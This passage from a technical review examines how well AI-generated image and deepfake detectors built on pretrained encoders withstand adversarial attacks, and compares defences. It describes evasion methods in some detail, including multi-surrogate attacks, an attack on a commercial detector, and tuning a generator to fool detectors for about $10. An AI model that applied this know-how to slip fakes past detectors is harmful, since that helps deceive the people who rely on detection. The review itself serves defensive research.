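The robust targets withstood attacks made with ordinary surrogates better than the ordinary targets did. Schlarmann and colleagues found the same with CLIP. Images altered to fool a system with ordinary CLIP badly damaged LLaVA's captions when LLaVA also used ordinary CLIP, but barely affected them when it used FARE. However, attacks made with robust surrogates harmed robust targets most.

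The proposed explanation is that robust networks rely on similar, visible features. In a photograph of an ostrich, the robust version of one network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background. An attack that disturbs the head and legs should work on any network that uses them. The explanation is plausible, but a few illustrated examples can't establish it.

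The attack behind the 13.2% was also eight times larger than the 2/255 changes the robust networks were trained to resist, so the result doesn't show that robust models fail within that limit. Even a direct attack at 5/255 reduced the accuracy of one of them, DenseNet121, from 63.5% to 8.1%. The experiment does show that robust models make better surrogates, since they also beat the ordinary surrogates against ordinary targets by about six points.

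This adds little risk for a detector built on a public robust encoder, because an attacker can already download that encoder and attack it directly. The main danger is to other systems, including those whose designs the attacker doesn't know.

### How much survives fine-tuning

The bound for a linear probe assumes that the encoder's features stay the same, but fine-tuning changes them. Nern and colleagues compared linear probes with full fine-tuning on two robust encoders, one trained on CIFAR-100 and the other on ImageNet. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered images, followed by accuracy under attack.

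| Robust encoder | New task | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% → 42.2% | 94.2% → 3.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84.0% → 56.2% | 95.1% → 40.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5% → 56.8% | 90.1% → 7.5% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.4% → 15.8% | 98.6% → 38.4% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2% → 0.0% | 95.7% → 63.5% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2% → 85.3% | 93.9% → 85.8% |

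Fine-tuning removed most of the CIFAR-100 encoder's robustness on two of the three tasks. Fine-tuning the ImageNet encoder did not reduce robustness on Intel Image and increased it on the other two tasks, where attacks had moved the frozen features furthest. Nern and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may be the better choice when attacks move the frozen features a lot, but six cases are too few to establish that as a rule.

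Engineers can also limit how far fine-tuning moves the features. Shafahi and colleagues added a loss penalty for changing the robust encoder's original features. They moved a robust CIFAR-100 encoder to CIFAR-10 and attacked it at 8/255. With almost no penalty, accuracy was 89.1% on unaltered images and 0.6% under attack. With a suitable penalty, it was 79.4% and 17.6%. The frozen encoder had scored 72.1% and 17.7%, so fine-tuning with the penalty raised ordinary accuracy by about seven points and left robustness almost unchanged.

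How well an encoder's robustness on ImageNet predicts its robustness on other tasks also depends on the type of attack. Çağatan and colleagues ranked eight encoders by how much accuracy each lost under attack on ImageNet, and again after transfer to other tasks. For attacks tailored to each image, the two rankings agreed well with linear probes (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all after fine-tuning (0.12). For a single pattern added to every image, they agreed well in both cases (0.83 and 0.88). This fits Ban and Dong's finding that fixed patterns built on a pretrained network can be used to attack fine-tuned versions of it.

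An engineer who fine-tunes a robust encoder therefore can't assume that the finished detector is robust, and has to attack it to find out. Most of this evidence comes from models that recognise everyday objects, and robust pretraining for deepfake detectors remains untested.

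## What the image features detect, and whether fine-tuning destroys it

Linear probes on frozen encoders are good at spotting AI-generated images, but accuracy alone doesn't show which differences between real and generated images the features capture. Those differences affect how long the detectors will keep working. If an encoder recognises fakes because its pretraining data contained many of them, its developers may have to keep adding new ones to that data. If it responds to a flaw that today's generators share, it should work until someone builds a generator without that flaw.

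### Learning from AI images on the web

Zhou and colleagues favour the first explanation. Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for pretraining, has included rapidly growing numbers of pages from two AI-image sites, Civitai and Liblib, since 2023. Recent encoders have therefore probably trained on many generated images, some with captions identifying them as AI-generated.

Encoders trained on images and captions can score how well a phrase matches a picture. Zhou and colleagues compared fake images from Chameleon with phrases about authenticity ("AI generated", "real"), content ("portrait", "sunset") and sources ("Midjourney"). The best match was "modern design" for CLIP, released in 2021, and "AI generated" for PE and MetaCLIP 2, both released in 2025. SigLIP 2 was also released in 2025, but its developers trained it on a dataset from 2022. Its best match was "genuine".

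The newer encoders might have memorised images that were already online, so Zhou and colleagues collected 3,000 pictures from Reddit's Midjourney forum in late 2025, after these encoders were released. PE and MetaCLIP 2 matched the pictures best with "midjourney_images".

These results are good evidence that pretraining taught some encoders what AI-generated images look like, but weaker evidence that this knowledge is why linear probes succeed. The first MetaCLIP, from 2023, also matched Chameleon's fakes with "AI generated", but a probe on it averaged only 65.4% in the wild, while a probe on SigLIP 2 reached 82.2%.

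An ordinary probe may simply fail to use what the encoder learned from captions. The text-based probe in *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* uses it directly, by starting from the weights

*w* = *t*(AI generated) − *t*(a real photo)

where *t* is the list of numbers that the text encoder produces for a phrase. The probe's first scores therefore measure how much better an image matches "AI generated" than "a real photo". Training on labelled images then adjusts the weights.

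With this start, PE's average in the wild rose from 84.8% to 92.9%. The two phrases alone gave 86.5% without any training images. Their meaning mattered, since swapping them before training lowered the final accuracy to 38.7%, and starting from "sunset" and "landscape" gave 79.1%. The text-based probe also used a much lower learning rate, which keeps the weights closer to their starting values, but a random start at the same rate scored only 84.3%.

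Of the five encoders tested, the text-based start helped the three that had matched Chameleon's fakes with "AI generated" (MetaCLIP 2, PE and MoEViE). It made no difference to SigLIP 2 and lowered OpenCLIP's score from 69.2% to 61.3%. OpenCLIP had matched the fakes with "modern design". The exposure hypothesis predicts this pattern, although five encoders are a small sample.

### Web images and satellite images

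Zhou and colleagues propose that DINOv3 learned to separate generated images from photographs because its web data contained both. It learned without captions, so it can't have associated fakes with the words "AI generated". The researchers compared two versions of the same seven-billion-weight network, one trained on about 1.7 billion web images and the other on 493 million satellite images.

Linear probes on the web and satellite versions correctly classified 93.3% and 94.8% of Chameleon's real photographs, respectively. But the probe on the web version detected 89.5% of the fakes, while the probe on the satellite version detected only 12.1%. On GenImage, their accuracies were 96.5% and 70.6%.

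Zhou and colleagues conclude that the ability depends entirely on exposure to generated images. The comparison can't establish that, because the satellite training set lacks ordinary photographs as well as AI-generated images. An encoder trained only on satellite images has learned little about faces, rooms or indoor lighting, and would probably struggle with many tasks that use everyday pictures. The satellite set is also less than a third the size of the other training set.

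Knowledge of ordinary photographs may matter most. *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* (2026) reports that the frozen CLIP encoder places real photographs close together in its feature space, and that most generated images fall outside that cluster. If so, an encoder that represents real photographs well could help detect fakes even if its pretraining data contained none. The satellite encoder would fail under this explanation too.

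UnivFD's results also show that an encoder's features can be useful without heavy exposure to generated images. CLIP came out in February 2021, before most of the diffusion generators in UnivFD's tests, yet the probe on CLIP averaged about 82% on generators outside ProGAN's family. Exposure may still have made later encoders much better.

### Regenerating a real photograph

In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) looked for an explanation in the images. They wanted pairs of images with the same content, one real and one generated, so that content could not explain any difference in a detector's score.

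They made these pairs with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model whose autoencoder compresses each image first and turns the result back into pixels at the end. At each noise-removal step in between, the generator predicts the noise *n* in the current version *x*ₜ and uses it to estimate the clean image:

clean estimate = (*x*ₜ − √*β*ₜ · *n*) / √(1 − *β*ₜ)

Here *β*ₜ measures how strong the noise is, from nearly 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The generator then mixes the estimate with a smaller amount of the same noise:

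next version = √(1 − *β*next) · clean estimate + √*β*next · *n*

These steps are deterministic, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture. The process can also run approximately in reverse. If *β* rises instead of falling, the two formulas gradually turn a real photograph into noise from which the generator can rebuild it.

Cozzolino and colleagues turned 1,000 photographs into noise to different depths, then used a generator to rebuild each one. Copies rebuilt from pure noise often differed visibly from the originals, but those taken up to about half that depth stayed very close to them. The score from a probe on DINOv3 rose sharply with depth and passed 0.5, the threshold for "fake", well before the content changed. The detector therefore can't have depended on mistakes such as an extra finger.

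#### Swapping frequency bands

They next took the copies rebuilt from 40% of the full depth that the detector had labelled fake. They split each copy and its photograph into low frequencies, which describe broad changes in brightness and colour, and high frequencies, which describe edges and fine texture. Then they combined the low frequencies of each photograph with the high frequencies of its copy, and vice versa.

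The detectors tended to label a hybrid according to the image that supplied its low frequencies, "fake" for the copy and "real" for the photograph. Restoring only a narrow band of the photograph's lowest frequencies was enough to change a copy's label from fake to real. The pattern held for DINOv3, DINOv3 adapted with LoRA, and MetaCLIP 2. It would help explain why these detectors tolerate moderate compression and resizing, which mainly damage fine detail.

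Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3*, found a similar preference with a different test. They filtered images from ten commercial generators by frequency before passing them to DINOv3. At one cutoff, accuracy was 16.2 points higher with only the low frequencies than with only the high ones. Blanking out half of the small patches in each image lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, while shuffling neighbouring patches lowered it by 5.6.

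Huang and colleagues infer that DINOv3 responds to errors in perspective, lighting and layout. The regeneration experiment makes it less likely that such errors are the main cause, because the copies keep the original's layout and the detector still labels them fake. Shuffling also produces images unlike DINOv3's training data, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

#### Less variety than real photographs

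Cozzolino and colleagues also tested whether the copies were less varied than the originals. They cut the compressed images into small blocks, found the main directions in which the blocks varied, and calculated each direction's share *p* of the total variance. They then computed

effective dimensionality = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

If four directions each account for 25% of the variance, the result is 4. If one accounts for 70% and the others for 10% each, the result is about 2.6, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

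Effective dimensionality and variance both fell as the photographs went deeper into the process. Effective dimensionality was lowest at about three-quarters of the full depth, then partly recovered. Stable Diffusion apparently keeps a photograph's content but loses some of its natural variety. The detectors could be picking up this loss, but the evidence is indirect because the measurements use Stable Diffusion's compressed images instead of DINOv3's features.

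#### Generators newer than the encoders

If many generators share this flaw, a detector should also work on new ones. Cozzolino and colleagues trained a DINOv3 probe with fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on images from PixelDiT, released in November 2025, and Scale-RAE, released in January 2026. Both generators differ considerably from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the probe had an AUC of 100% on both. They are also newer than DINOv3, so it can't have memorised their images. However, the regeneration and frequency tests used only two versions of Stable Diffusion, so it is still unclear whether the probe detected the newer generators' images from the same traces.

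### Photographs that have only passed through an autoencoder

Both research groups also encoded and decoded real photographs with a generator's autoencoder, without any denoising in between. Zhou and colleagues counted the resulting images as fakes. The DINOv3 probe flagged 3.0% of the images from the autoencoder in SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, and 0.4% of those from the one in Stable Diffusion 3.5. DDA, which is trained with such reconstructions as fakes, flagged 94.9% and 68.2%. Zhou and colleagues call the new encoders essentially blind to the traces autoencoders leave and list this as a serious limitation.

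Cozzolino and colleagues counted photographs as real even after a pass through Stable Diffusion 1.4's autoencoder. Their detector classified 95.5% of these photographs as real, compared with 97.9% before the pass, and they treat this as robustness.

The detectors behaved similarly in both studies, and the better description depends on the detector's purpose. A news editor checking whether an event happened would want these photographs to pass, because they still show what the camera recorded. It would be a problem if anyone could make a genuine photograph look fake by running it through an autoencoder. But a forensic examiner may want to know whether an AI tool has processed a file at all. Some AI editors rebuild the whole picture to change one part of it, so autoencoder traces could be evidence of an edit.

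The trace that DINOv3 detects comes mainly from the noise-removal process, since the score stays low when an image only passes through the autoencoder and rises when the generator adds and removes noise. The probe also perfectly separated real photographs from images made by PixelDiT, which has no autoencoder.

### How both explanations could be true

The exposure hypothesis is about how an encoder acquired its features, whereas the frequency tests examine what those features respond to. An encoder could learn from millions of generated web images that their broad patterns of brightness and colour differ slightly from those in photographs. It would then also respond to images from a new generator with the same flaw. The success on PixelDiT and Scale-RAE rules out exposure to those two generators, but not to earlier generators that leave similar traces.

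Encoders may also rely on different evidence. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, PE's accuracy fell to 77.8% under heavy blurring, while DINOv3 and MetaCLIP 2 held up better. PE seems to depend more on fine detail, but Cozzolino and colleagues didn't include it in their frequency tests.

A controlled pretraining experiment could show how much exposure to generated images matters. Researchers could collect photographs taken before 2021, when there were few generated images online, and train several copies of one encoder on them. Each copy would get the same number of images, with generated images replacing 0%, 1% or 10% of the photographs. They would then train the same probe on each encoder and test it on images from generators inside and outside the pretraining mix.

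If the encoder trained without generated images did as well as the others, knowledge of real photographs would be enough for detection. If training on generated images helped only with the generators the encoder had seen, it would mostly have learned traces particular to them. If it also helped with unfamiliar generators, the encoder would have learned traces that generators share, and repeating the frequency swap would show whether those traces were at low frequencies. For encoders trained on captions, another copy could be trained on the same generated images with phrases such as "AI generated" removed from their captions.

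Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no such experiment, because retraining encoders with billions of weights takes too much compute. A smaller encoder might be enough for the experiment. In Cozzolino and colleagues' tests, a DINOv3 with about 300 million weights had an average AUC of 94.1%, compared with 98.8% for the largest version.

### Does fine-tuning destroy the useful features?

Zhou and colleagues argue that even light fine-tuning overwrites what the encoder learned in pretraining. They applied LoRA to three encoders and trained them on GenImage's Stable Diffusion 1.4 images. PE's accuracy on Chameleon fell from 95.9% to 71.9% with a LoRA rank of 4 and to 63.5% with a rank of 8. However, Cozzolino and colleagues, who also trained on fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, found that LoRA slightly improved DINOv3.

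The table compares these results with two others. All figures are percentages.

| Study | Encoder | Test and measure | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | PE | Chameleon, accuracy | 95.9 | 63.5–71.9 |
| Zhou and colleagues | DINOv3 | Chameleon, accuracy | 91.4 | 71.8–80.3 |
| Cozzolino and colleagues | DINOv3 | Ten generators, AUC | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* | DINOv3 (smaller) | GenImage, AUC | 98.8 | 95.0–99.7 |
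| Huang and colleagues | DINOv3 (smaller) | Ten commercial generators, accuracy | 75.0 | 74.5–75.1 |

The choice of encoder explains part of the conflict, since DINOv3 lost less accuracy than PE in Zhou and colleagues' own tests. MetaCLIP 2's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 81.7% at rank 4 but only to 88.0% at rank 8, so a higher LoRA rank didn't always reduce accuracy more.

The measures also differ. A detector that ranked images perfectly before and after fine-tuning would keep an AUC of 100%, but its accuracy would fall to 50% if every fake's score dropped below the threshold.

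Accuracy alone can't show whether this happened to PE, but changing the threshold can affect accuracy this much. For one variant of the text-based probe on PE, raising the threshold improved accuracy in the wild from 77.1% to 96.6% and lowered accuracy on standard benchmarks from 95.1% to 87.7%.

The training images may matter even more. *Where Detectors Fail* points out that GenImage has a compression bias, because its real photographs are JPEG files and its fakes are not. A network with adjustable weights can learn to detect compression instead of generation. It would then tend to classify fakes from social media as real, because they have usually been compressed too. Cozzolino and colleagues used a version of GenImage that corrects this bias, while Zhou and colleagues appear to have used the standard one. With the corrected version, DINOv3 still relied mainly on low frequencies after LoRA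 fine-tuning, rather than on fine detail.

Cozzolino and colleagues' test was probably also easier, because it compared camera photographs with images straight from ten generators, whereas Chameleon's images come from the web. Most of the improvement from LoRA was on images from one generator, Adobe's Firefly, where the AUC rose from 92.2% to 97.4%.

When training stops also makes a large difference. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* describes a DINOv3 detector trained with LoRA on XPlainVerse, a large collection of fakes with written explanations. Of the versions saved during training, the one that did best on held-out XPlainVerse images had an AUC of 95.0% on GenImage, below the frozen encoder's 98.8%. The one that did best on Chameleon had 99.7%.

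Both versions scored 99.9% on XPlainVerse, so that score gave almost no indication of which would generalise. Choosing by Chameleon also raised the AUC on Chameleon to 97.2%, compared with 79.9% for the frozen encoder, but that isn't a fair test because Chameleon had guided the choice. The improvement on GenImage is better evidence. An engineer fine-tuning an encoder therefore needs labelled images from a second source to decide when to stop, and from a third for the final test.

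Huang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether fine-tuning destroys useful information. They fine-tuned DINOv3 on 360,000 photographs and an equal number of fakes from one generator, then trained a new linear probe on the resulting features. Over ten passes through the data, the probe's accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the frozen encoder's 75.0%. Fine-tuning therefore preserved the useful information but did not meaningfully improve accuracy.

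Fine-tuning can also improve accuracy in the wild. ARA, the specialised detector that beat the frozen DINOv3 probe there, adapts DINOv3's weights. *Where Detectors Fail* reports that better training fakes can improve a fine-tuned detector. DINOv2 scored 77.0% on Chameleon when trained on photographs and their Stable Diffusion 2.1 reconstructions. Adding realistic fakes from a generator trained to make them hard to detect raised this to 86.6%.

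Zhou and colleagues' results are a good reason not to trust a detector fine-tuned on one generator's images, but they don't show that LoRA inevitably destroys pretrained features. A direct test would repeat their PE experiment on both the standard and the corrected GenImage, and report AUC as well as accuracy on Chameleon. Training a new probe on the adapted features would then show whether PE had lost the information or the detector had stopped using it.

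## How much knowing the pretrained model helps someone evade a detector

Someone trying to get a fake past a detector usually can't inspect the detector. They may still be able to guess which public encoder its developers used, because only a few are popular. Since 2024, several research groups have attacked detectors of deepfakes and AI-generated images, varying how much the attacker knows.

### Sixty deepfake detectors

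In September 2026, Mamede and colleagues published the most controlled comparison so far, covering 60 detectors that combined six backbone designs, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Three designs are convolutional networks, which build features from small neighbourhoods of pixels, and three are transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image from the start. In pretraining, each network learned to recognise either objects in ImageNet or people's faces. The researchers then fine-tuned all its weights on face swaps, altered expressions, wholly generated faces, edited faces or all four.

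For each detector, they altered 2,000 fakes by up to 8/255 so that the detector would label them real, then tried the altered fakes on the other 59 detectors. They used two attacks, AutoAttack and CW-EOT. CW-EOT searches for a change that still works after small random rotations, shifts, rescaling and noise. Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time against the detector they targeted.

To isolate the effect of pretraining, Mamede and colleagues kept the designs and training sets of both detectors fixed and compared attack success rates with and without the same pretraining. They measured the other properties in the same way. The table gives the average gain in attack success, in percentage points.

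| What the two detectors share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone design | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training set | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

Even after full fine-tuning, attacks transferred better between networks with matching pretraining. In most of the pretraining comparisons, the two networks had different architectures, so they couldn't have started from the same weights and shared only the pretraining task and images. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' theory that networks trained on similar data learn the same non-robust features.

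It is less clear why the two attacks rank the properties differently. Mamede and colleagues suggest that networks with a shared design respond alike to small changes, that networks trained on shared data learn similar patterns, and that each attack exploits one kind of similarity more than the other. This remains a guess because they didn't measure the networks' gradients or features.

The researchers also trained each detector only once, so they can't tell how much the results depend on chance in training. The detectors were mediocre outside their specialities. Those trained on one type of fake had an average AUC of 93.1% on that type, but across all 60 detectors the average was 75.3% on the full mixture and 62.6% on a mixture from another source. A detector that only just catches many fakes is probably easier to fool. The main pattern still held when the researchers left out any one design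 or training set.

### Choosing the best surrogate for each image

Averaged over all surrogates, the attacks succeeded 7.21% of the time with AutoAttack and 19.52% with CW-EOT. These averages are low partly because they include many surrogates that were a poor match for the target.

Mamede and colleagues calculated how well an attacker could do by always using the best surrogate for each image. They counted an image as a success if any altered version of it fooled the target. Success averaged 64.48% even when they excluded every surrogate that had the target's backbone design or had trained on all of the target's fakes. It averaged 96.37% when they excluded only the target itself.

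For a target trained on one type of fake, the strict rule leaves 30 surrogates, one for each combination of five other designs, two kinds of pretraining and three other training sets. Using two attacks on each surrogate gives 60 altered versions of each image. If each version had an independent 5% chance of working, at least one would work 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.95. The real chances aren't independent, but the example shows that many weak attempts can add up to a high success rate.

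An attacker with no feedback wouldn't know which of the 60 versions to use. To reach 64.48%, they would have to keep submitting versions to the target until one passed, which the defender might notice. The figure is therefore an upper bound for these surrogates and attacks, although a better attack could exceed it. The strict rule also allows surrogates with the target's kind of pretraining, so it doesn't represent an attacker whose models share nothing with the target.

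### Knowing only the frozen backbone

*Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who knows the detector's encoder, including its weights, but not the classifier on top. The detectors used frozen CLIP, Swin (a transformer usually trained on labelled images) or DINOv2, each with a small two-layer classifier. The attacker trains a substitute classifier on real and fake images, then uses it to guide the attack. The perturbation limit was again 8/255.

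The table gives the share of correctly classified images that each attack flipped. The last row is for a simpler attack that pushes the encoder's features away from their original values without using examples of real and fake images.

| What the attacker uses | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole detector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| The backbone and a substitute classifier | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
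| The backbone alone | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Keeping the classifier secret gave the CLIP and Swin detectors almost no protection. Changing the number of layers in the CLIP detector's classifier didn't protect it either. Attacks using a substitute classifier trained on only 100 real and 100 fake images succeeded 98.5% of the time.

Those results assume that the attacker has the developers' own training images. With a different collection, the attack's success rate against CLIP fell to 0.85. It fell to 0.70 when the attacker also didn't know how the developers had cropped, blurred and compressed their images during training, which is probably the most realistic case.

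The simpler attack resembles one in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) that worked almost as well in ordinary image recognition as an attack with full knowledge of the target. The simpler attack probably did worse here because an encoder represents many differences between images besides the one between real and fake, so a large shift in the features may not affect that one.

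Musso and colleagues attribute DINOv2's resistance to its stable features and to register tokens, extra inputs that absorb stray information inside the network. But even an attacker with full knowledge succeeded only 62% of the time. Pulfer and colleagues removed nearly all of DINOv2's classification accuracy with much smaller changes, so a stronger attack would probably beat this detector too.

The detectors in this study had AUCs of only 0.79 to 0.88 before the attack, and all had frozen encoders. Musso and colleagues leave fully fine-tuned detectors to future work. The 60-detector study did fine-tune its networks, but it didn't test an attacker who has only the target's exact pretrained weights.

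### From one surrogate to several

Earlier studies gave more reason to expect that attackers who don't know the encoder would often fail. In *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*, De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024) tested four convolutional detectors and four built on CLIP. Attacks tailored to each image always succeeded when the attacker knew the whole detector. When the surrogate detector and the target came from different families, the attacks succeeded less than 46% of the time at a perturbation limit of 8/255 and less than 64% at 16/255.

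The researchers traced the difference to frequency. Attacks on CLIP-based detectors mainly changed low and medium frequencies, while attacks on convolutional detectors mainly changed medium and high ones. As the researchers filtered out more fine detail, a convolutional detector also started to fail before a comparable CLIP-based one.

Even within the convolutional family, attacks transferred well between three detectors but not to the fourth, the only one that shrank the image in its first layer. Shrinking the image early also hurt steganalysis, so this design choice seems to affect both what a detector can find and which attacks work on it.

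Later studies confirm that a single surrogate from the wrong family usually works poorly. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested attacks limited to 16/255. Under attacks built on one CLIP-based detector, other CLIP-based detectors lost at least 77.6% of their AUC, while two convolutional detectors lost at most 5.5%.

Attacks transfer better when the attacker uses several surrogates. Eddoubi and colleagues built each altered image to fool six detectors at once, then tested it on a seventh. Each detector lost between 54.7% and 97.6% of its AUC when it was the one left out. The AUC of the same two convolutional detectors fell from 0.99 to 0.13 and 0.26. A change that has to fool six detectors is more likely to exploit weaknesses that a seventh shares.

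Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, found the same at the smaller limit of 8/255. The AUC of UnivFD, the linear probe on CLIP, fell from 91.4% to 18.0% under attacks built on another CLIP-based detector, but only to 80.5% and 77.5% with convolutional surrogates. The next table gives the average AUC of all four detectors they tested, none of which served as a surrogate against itself.

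| Attack | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 87.5% |
| One surrogate | 48.8% |
| Three surrogates together | 14.0% |
| Three surrogates, with random resizing during the attack | 2.0% |

The strongest attack still worked after the resizing and compression typical of social media, with an average AUC below 10%. Pulfer and colleagues' altered images had failed after resizing, but a defender can't rely on resizing to stop an attacker who plans for it.

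Both groups altered real photographs as well as fakes, pushing each towards the wrong class. Someone disguising a fake normally controls only the fake, so a detector's AUC would fall less in practice. The changes in RAID are also large enough that Eddoubi and colleagues don't call them imperceptible.

Results varied a great deal among detectors that weren't in the RAID attack. Two probes on DINOv2, one with register tokens and one without, lost 12.6% and 14.7% of their AUC, so the register tokens made little difference. Random noise within the same limits had lowered the AUC of the seven original detectors by about 10% to 16% on average, so the attack may have done little more to these probes than noise would.

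Yet DDA, which also uses DINOv2, lost 62.9%, possibly because two of the seven surrogates were trained, like DDA, on photographs rebuilt by an image generator. If so, a detector's training data can make it vulnerable to an attack even when none of the surrogates uses its encoder.

### Hiding the backbone

Keeping the pretrained model secret does help against an attacker who makes a single wrong guess. In Musso and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate fell from nearly 1.00 to about 0.56 when the attacker mistook CLIP for Swin or the reverse. It was 0.08 to 0.10 when the target used DINOv2 and the attacker guessed CLIP or Swin, and about 0.30 when the attacker wrongly guessed DINOv2.

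But an attacker can combine several guesses. Mavali and colleagues used their four academic detectors together to alter 200 images, then submitted them to HIVE, a commercial detector whose design they didn't know. HIVE's AUC fell from 98.9% to 76.6%. With false alarms limited to 5%, it caught 30% of the fakes instead of 99%. The test was small and included altered real photographs, but HIVE's team confirmed the results.

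Reconstruction-based detectors pass an image through a generator's autoencoder and measure how much it changes, since a generator's own images tend to change less than real photographs. Anyone who makes an image with an open generator already has its autoencoder, so little about these detectors is secret. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, attacked three detectors that use this measurement directly, without a trained classifier. Changes of 3/255 or 4/255 generally reduced the detectors to guessing or worse. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) reports that attacks on reconstruction-based detectors also transfer when the attacker doesn't know the target's training data or detection method.

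Keeping training data private may protect a detector more than keeping its classifier secret. Private data lowered attack success against the frozen CLIP detector by 15 points, or by 30 when the image processing was also secret. In the 60-detector study, sharing training data raised CW-EOT's success by 19 points. Even so, Mamede and colleagues conclude that hiding the model and its data doesn't make a detector robust, and the HIVE test supports that conclusion.

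### Mixing encoders

De Rosa and colleagues proposed that CLIP-based and convolutional detectors complement each other because they rely on different frequencies. A platform could run both and flag an image if either one calls it fake. An attack built on only one of them would then often fail, but false alarms would rise. If each detector independently flagged 3% of real photographs as fake, the pair would flag almost 6%.

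Attackers who use several surrogates can target this defence directly by searching for one change that fools both families. Mixing families still makes the attacker do more work, but it can't be the only protection.

Combining models in a detector helps even less when they all work the same way. Demchenko and colleagues tested detectors that combined three autoencoders from different generators. Attacks built on any one of the three remained effective because all three parts of the detector measure how well an autoencoder can rebuild the image.

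One of the detectors, RDD, can also score how well a generator's noise-removal network handles the image, and this score, which is based on a different principle, was more useful. On unaltered Midjourney images, its accuracy was close to chance. It improved as the attack got stronger, because the alterations made the images less like what the network had learned. The score helped considerably against one of the two attacks but much less against the more effective one, and the test used only 100 fakes.

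### Adversarial training

Developers can also train the detector itself on attacked images. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) did this in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* with five deepfake detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of manipulated faces. They tested the detectors on FaceForensics++ and on Celeb-DF, which contains a different kind of face swap. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that the detectors got wrong, averaged over three attacks with a limit of 9/255.

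| Attacked images used in training | FaceForensics++, same design as surrogate | FaceForensics++, different design | Celeb-DF, same design | Celeb-DF, different design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| One-step attack, own design | 31.5 | 37.1 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| Many-step attack, own design | 20.2 | 34.2 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| Three attacks, all five designs | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

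On FaceForensics++, the most varied training nearly eliminated the errors and lowered the AUC on unattacked images only from 95.4% to 94.3%. On Celeb-DF, the same training didn't help, and training on the one-step attack clearly made the results worse. Some of the Celeb-DF errors would have occurred without an attack.

The 5.2% covers only attacks that Serrano and colleagues built on the original, undefended detectors. An attacker with access to a hardened detector could attack it directly, and the experiment doesn't measure how often this would succeed. The hardened detectors were also worse at resisting unfamiliar attacks. When the researchers trained on two attacks and tested on the third, the error rate was about 30% to 36% for surrogates of the same design.

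Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, got a much worse result. Every version of adversarial training they used left their detectors of AI-generated images at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. The detectors' features stopped carrying information about which images were fake, though the same kind of network didn't collapse when it learned to tell dogs from cats. A likely reason, as with Salman and colleagues' fine distinctions, is that a permitted change can erase the faint signs of generation.

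The two studies may disagree because their training differed. Serrano and colleagues prepared their attacked images in advance and mixed them with four times as many ordinary ones. Standard adversarial training generates new attacks against the network as it learns, which are much harder for it to resist.

Zhang and colleagues instead propose TRIM, which leaves the detector unchanged. It reverses the detector's answer when the detector's confidence is suspiciously high or low, or when the answer changes a lot after the image is blurred, cropped and flipped. They added the second check because an attacker who knows about the first can keep the detector's confidence within the normal range.

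Starting from a robust encoder avoids adversarial training on fakes. Mavali and colleagues replaced the CLIP encoder in UnivFD with two versions made robust by Schlarmann and colleagues' method, and trained only the probe. The AUC on unattacked images fell from 91.4% to 88.3% with the milder version and 84.4% with the stronger one. Under their most effective attack, the AUC rose from almost zero to over 60% with the milder version and over 70% with the stronger one.

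This is direct evidence that a detector of AI-generated images can inherit robustness from its encoder. But Mavali and colleagues reused the attacks from their earlier experiments. The robust encoders are also public, so an attacker could design an attack for one of them. That attack would probably work better, especially since attacks designed on one robust model seem to transfer particularly well to other robust models.

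## Whether reusing general features favours misuse or defence

Reuse may help defenders mainly by reducing the work of building a detector. A public encoder supplies most of what a detector needs, so a small team can train one on a few thousand labelled examples and retrain it quickly when attackers change their methods. Reuse may also help attackers, because they can download the same encoder, search it for weaknesses, and use one weakness against many systems.

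Viswanath's *Investigating Foundation Models Through the Lens of Security* gives evidence from deepfake detection for both arguments. Viswanath's group built surrogate detectors on public encoders, then adjusted an image generator until the surrogates classified its fakes as real. This attack slightly changes the picture's content instead of adding noise, and it sends no queries to the target detector. Making 840 such images cost $10 in cloud computing. A surrogate built on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images, worked better than one built on an encoder trained on 14 million.

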